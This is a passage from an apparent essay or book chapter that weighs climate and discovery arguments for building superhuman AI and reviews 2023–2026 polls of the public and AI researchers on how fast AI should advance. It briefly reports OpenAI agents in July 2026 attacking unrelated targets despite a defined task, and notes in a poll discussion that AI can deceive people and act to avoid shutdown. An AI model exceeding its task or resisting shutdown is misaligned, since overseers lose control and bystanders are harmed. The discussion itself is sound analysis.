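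Suppose that a superhuman AI invents something that cuts the world's emissions by a tenth for twenty years. That would save 70 billion tonnes, so trying to build the AI would reduce emissions on average if the chance of success were more than 5%. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* is therefore wrong to suggest that the attempt could cause human extinction by worsening climate change. Data centres would have to grow far beyond anything the IEA projects before their emissions could do that.

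But superhuman AI would save the full 70 billion tonnes only if nobody would have made the invention without it. If people using narrow AI would have made it five years later, superhuman AI would save only five years of those emissions, or 17.5 billion tonnes, and the chance of success would have to exceed 20%. The chance would have to be higher still if the invention spread slowly.

Complacency about climate change could add more emissions than AI's electricity use. If governments expect AI to solve the problem and postpone a 10% cut in emissions by one year, the delay adds 3.5 billion tonnes, as much as the extra data centres would emit in ten years. Schmidt's remark that the world would miss its climate goals anyway could encourage such delays, although he might reply that governments were missing those goals long before he said so.

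The calculation also leaves out the danger from the AI itself. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. To justify building superhuman AI on climate grounds, someone would have to believe that it would prevent at least that many more deaths than slower, safer methods would. That belief is much harder to defend than the claim that the AI would offset its own emissions.

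### Would an invention be enough?

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that climate change persists partly because so many self-interested parties would have to act together to stop it. Understanding the problem better doesn't remove that difficulty. Governments already know that burning coal warms the planet, and those that keep burning it usually do so because it is cheap, because voters work in the mines, or because they expect others to keep burning it. A superhuman AI might propose a perfect treaty, but governments would still have to sign it and comply with it.

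The chapter also describes a dilemma about control, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system that solves problems people can't would need the freedom to set its own goals, gather information and make its own plans. It could then choose goals that are bad for people. But if its developers restrict it to keep it safe, they may prevent it from finding the answer they wanted.

This dilemma seems less severe for a well-defined task. A system could look for a cheaper battery without choosing its own purpose, and people could test the battery before using it. But a precise goal evidently doesn't guarantee that an AI will pursue it acceptably. The agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 had a defined task too, but still attacked unrelated targets.

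The best reply to the coordination objection is that a cheap enough invention makes agreement less necessary. Factory owners don't need a treaty to persuade them to buy the cheapest electricity. Stern and colleagues consider matching the price of existing products crucial for adoption. They expect AI to speed up the adoption of solar and wind power only a little, because both are already so cheap and attractive. This supports the reply, since low prices have persuaded many people who care little about the climate. It also means that some of the most important inventions in electricity already exist, and much of the remaining work is building grids and storage.

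Cheap carbon removal could help even more, because a few rich countries could pay for it without waiting for everyone else. Removing 10 billion tonnes a year at $100 a tonne would cost $1 trillion, about 1% of the world economy. At $10 a tonne it would cost $100 billion, and a small group of governments could plausibly share that cost. They would still have to agree on who pays, since every country would benefit whether or not it contributed, but agreement would be easier in a small group than among all the world's governments.

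Physics limits how cheap carbon removal can become. Even a perfect machine would need about 125 kilowatt-hours to separate a tonne of carbon dioxide from ordinary air, because the gas makes up so little of it. Removing 10 billion tonnes a year would therefore take at least 1,250 TWh, which is more than all data centres are expected to use in 2030. Real machines need many times the minimum, so a better design could save a lot of energy, but it would still need an enormous supply of clean electricity.

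The defenders also have some evidence that solving environmental problems depends partly on invention. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the cuts needed to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. According to the IEA's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*, AI could speed up innovation in batteries and solar panels. Google DeepMind's GNoME, a narrow AI system, has already identified more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, some of which might be useful for producing or storing energy. Most of the work of making and testing such materials comes after they are identified.

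### How soon help could arrive

The chapter concludes that superhuman AI would almost certainly come too late to help much. It argues that today's methods are unlikely to lead even to AGI, and that there is no good reason to assume fluency with language would carry over to scientific creativity.

METR found in 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This weakens those doubts, because it suggests that AI already speeds up research in at least one field. Someone writing the chapter today would have less reason to be confident that superhuman AI is far away, though the finding doesn't show that it is close.

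AI research is unusually well suited to AI, though, because researchers can test new ideas on a computer, whereas a new battery has to survive years of charging and a new way to remove carbon has to work outdoors in all weathers. New technology can also be slow to replace old equipment, since a coal plant can run for forty years and a car for fifteen. If a superhuman AI appeared in 2030 and developed a cheap, reliable replacement for some polluting technology by 2035, and owners replaced their old equipment only as it wore out, much of it would still be running in 2045. An invention cheap enough to make people scrap working equipment would spread faster, and a superhuman AI might also speed up testing and help run the factories.

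Adoption of existing AI tools is already slow. An IEA survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier to using more AI. Much of the equipment has no digital connection, and open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. More capable AI could help with the skills shortage by installing and running the software, so that companies wouldn't need to hire specialists. But it couldn't use data that a company refuses to share, or adjust a boiler that has no digital controls.

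## Surveys of experts and the public on how fast to go

Surveys can show whether people accept a risk that others are taking on their behalf. This matters most for the discovery argument, whose third premise weighs the value of a discovery against a danger to everyone. Surveys can't establish whether China would stop if the United States did, or whether a superhuman AI would arrive in time to help with climate change. Most of the polls are American, although Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk.

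### Is AI moving too fast?

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 80% thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and just under half said the same about competing with China. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that the interviews took place from 24 to 28 September 2026 and that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answered "too fast".

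Earlier polls gave similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. In May, YouGov (2026) found 71% and 2%. Both polls came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the similar results give no sign that the attack changed many people's minds about the pace of AI. But pollsters word their questions differently, which could hide a real change.

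People who say "too fast" may not be thinking about superhuman AI. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A truck driver who expects to lose his job to a self-driving truck may well want AI to slow down, but narrow AI could be enough to replace him.

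*Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Respondents preferred to slow down, yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both could happen if China slowed down too, or if the United States had a large enough lead to give some of it up.

### What Americans say about superhuman AI

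Fewer polls ask about superhuman AI directly. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Of those surveyed, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed. The statement is easy to agree with because it doesn't mention anything people might lose by waiting.

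The Future of Life Institute's poll offered a wider choice of answers. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The survey first described superhuman AI as systems that far exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said nobody should ever develop it and 34% said developers should do so only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible, according to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

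Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, summed this up in its press release as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." This overstates the result, because the 95% includes people who were undecided or were happy for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) counts 16% of adults as "bought in" to development under current conditions and another 16% as ambiguous. Even so, a clear majority, 64%, wanted a ban or proof of safety first.

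The poll also covered reasons for building superhuman AI. Of the respondents, 59% called competing with other countries a good reason, and 67% said the same of solving all major scientific challenges. None of its questions covered whether the discovery would be worth making for its own sake. Climate change appeared only in the questions about "expert-level" AI (roughly AGI), where 66% called addressing it a good reason, compared with 83% for curing diseases.

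Most people saw some merit in the race argument. Many also seem to accept a version of the inevitability premise, since 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI and only 23% thought something would prevent it. Yet hardly any wanted to race. They may have thought other reasons were stronger, since 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI.

The institute campaigns for a ban, and its questionnaire's description of superhuman AI may have influenced the answers. Respondents read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks". They also read that supporters promise "enormous benefits", so the text was not one-sided. But respondents who had never thought about the subject first learned about it from this description, a few minutes before giving an opinion.

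### How the wording changes the answer

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters' support for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, depended on the alternative offered. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. A campaigner for a ban and an AI company could therefore both quote the poll accurately in support of opposite positions.

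The second result is consistent with the 82% who wanted developers to demonstrate control first. The ban would have stopped every system more powerful than today's, including many far short of superhuman AI. The standards included guardrails to keep AI from evading human control. Many voters may want better AI but not a superhuman AI that nobody can control.

Mentioning China seems to matter much less. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Gallup report polls that made people choose between speed and care without naming a rival. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describe two other polls that mentioned China.

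| Poll | Who answered | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swartz (China named) | 2,702 registered voters, 3–7 April 2026 | Whether to have stricter rules even if the lead might go to China | A majority for stricter rules |
| Balara (China named) | Registered voters, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
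| Axios (no rival) | Americans, 2025 | Slowly and right first time, or quickly with some mistakes | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Gallup (no rival) | Adults, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if progress is slower, or develop as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% fastest, 11% unsure |

The Fox News poll that Balara describes found slightly less support for speed than the Axios poll, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of China made people want speed. But the two polls also differed in other ways. For example, Fox offered "careful" development, which sounds more appealing than "slow".

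A proper test of how mentioning China affects answers would ask half of a sample a question that mentions China and the other half the same question without it. An AI Policy Institute poll of 1,118 Americans in September 2023 instead put the "better us than China" argument in five different questions, and a majority rejected it every time, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. That suggests the result doesn't depend on one particular wording, but it can't show how many people the mention of China persuaded. Even academic surveys often skip such tests. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which reports on a repeated American survey, says its researchers did not systematically vary the framing of their questions because of concerns about length.

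People sound more enthusiastic about the race when nobody mentions its downsides. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a "resounding yes" from 2,000 Americans on whether AI is a contest their country must win. Pew Research Center (2026) found less enthusiasm in June, when 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% said it was somewhat important and 22% said it was not too important or not at all. Politicians who favour racing can cite such figures to show that many people would like to win, but the figures don't measure what people would risk for it.

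### China and Europe

The polls above don't show whether people in rival countries feel the same. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that asked people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI "requires regulation". Agreement was strong in all seven countries. It was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and somewhat lower in Germany.

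This is only limited evidence that the Chinese public opposes an unrestrained race, because the question was about regulation. Someone can want strict rules on deepfakes and still want AI to advance as fast as possible. China's government also regulates AI already, so a Chinese respondent who agreed was endorsing official policy. We would learn more from asking people in both countries whether they would accept a slowdown if the other country slowed down too.

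### What AI researchers want

The latest survey of researchers is very small. From 1 to 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had worked on AI papers. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Both can be true if enough of the others wanted to stop.

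Even a perfectly random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, so the survey can't show whether most researchers want a slowdown. Nearly half of the respondents expected AI to have a fairly good or very good effect on humanity in the long run.

The research group AI Impacts has run much larger surveys since 2016. In 2023, it asked researchers how fast AI would have to advance worldwide over the following five years to leave them most hopeful about humanity's future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that they disagreed about whether faster or slower would be better, but that fewer favored large changes from the current speed than small ones.

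Respondents also had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so nobody could gain on a rival. A researcher who answered "slower" might therefore still oppose an American slowdown that China didn't join, and anyone who answered "faster" must have had a reason other than beating a rival, such as the benefits of AI. The answers also date from 2023, when "the current speed" was slower than it is now.

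AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It is useful mainly as evidence of researchers' growing worry. The median researcher gave a 10% chance, up from 5% a year earlier, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report. The average was 18.3% because some researchers gave very high figures.

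Only about 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. The survey also probably included too few staff from frontier labs, which have published less in recent years. The estimates are judgements, because there are no past cases of superhuman AI from which to calculate the risk. They still show that most of the researchers who disagree about speed think there is some danger.

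Researchers' views may depend partly on the work they do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals and found that safety researchers mostly wanted to build AGI "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. But safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people.

### Open letters

A poll tries to reach people whether or not they care about a subject, but only people who agree with an open letter sign it. A long list of signatures therefore shows that a view has committed and perhaps well-informed supporters, but not how common the view is.

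The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories came from more than one political camp. They included five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 others.

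The statement demands public buy-in as well as technical safety. The public could refuse a system even if every scientist agreed it was safe, perhaps because people didn't want to live alongside something cleverer than themselves. It is hard to decide what would count as buy-in. A 60% majority in one American poll would not show that people in India or Nigeria agreed.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another letter, Pacing the Frontier. They deserve more attention than celebrities do, because they know the technology and risked annoying their employers. But we can't infer from their number what most of their colleagues think. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about promotion or never seen the letter.

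### Does uninformed opinion count?

Many people who answer these polls know little about AI. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, but in Pew's June survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 33% were unsure. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings.

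The firm Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge of what AI can already do. Among those who scored high, 72% wanted a ban on superhuman AI or proof of safety first, compared with 49% of those who scored low. Some of this link between knowledge and caution comes from the choice of questions. People earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so anyone who follows the debate about AI's dangers would do well on the test.

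People who work in AI were much more relaxed, and 52% supported unrestricted development. Yet even more of them supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. This suggests that even people in the field sometimes agree with whatever a pollster proposes.

People don't need expertise to refuse a risk, any more than a patient needs to know chemistry to decline an experimental drug. If the public is badly informed about superhuman AI, that is a reason to inform people before building it.

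We leave aircraft design to engineers and regulators because they broadly agree on what is safe and have a long record of getting it right. A defender of the race can answer that we should leave decisions about superhuman AI to experts too. But AI researchers have no such record with superhuman AI, and half of those in the 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 10% or more.

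Polls are still a crude way to find out what people would consent to. The phrase "until it is proven safe" leaves open how much proof is enough, and a healthy thirty-year-old might want more proof than someone dying of a disease that AI might cure. None of these surveys measured what chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for a given benefit, so they can show that most Americans reject the present race, but not how safe superhuman AI would have to be for most Americans to accept it.
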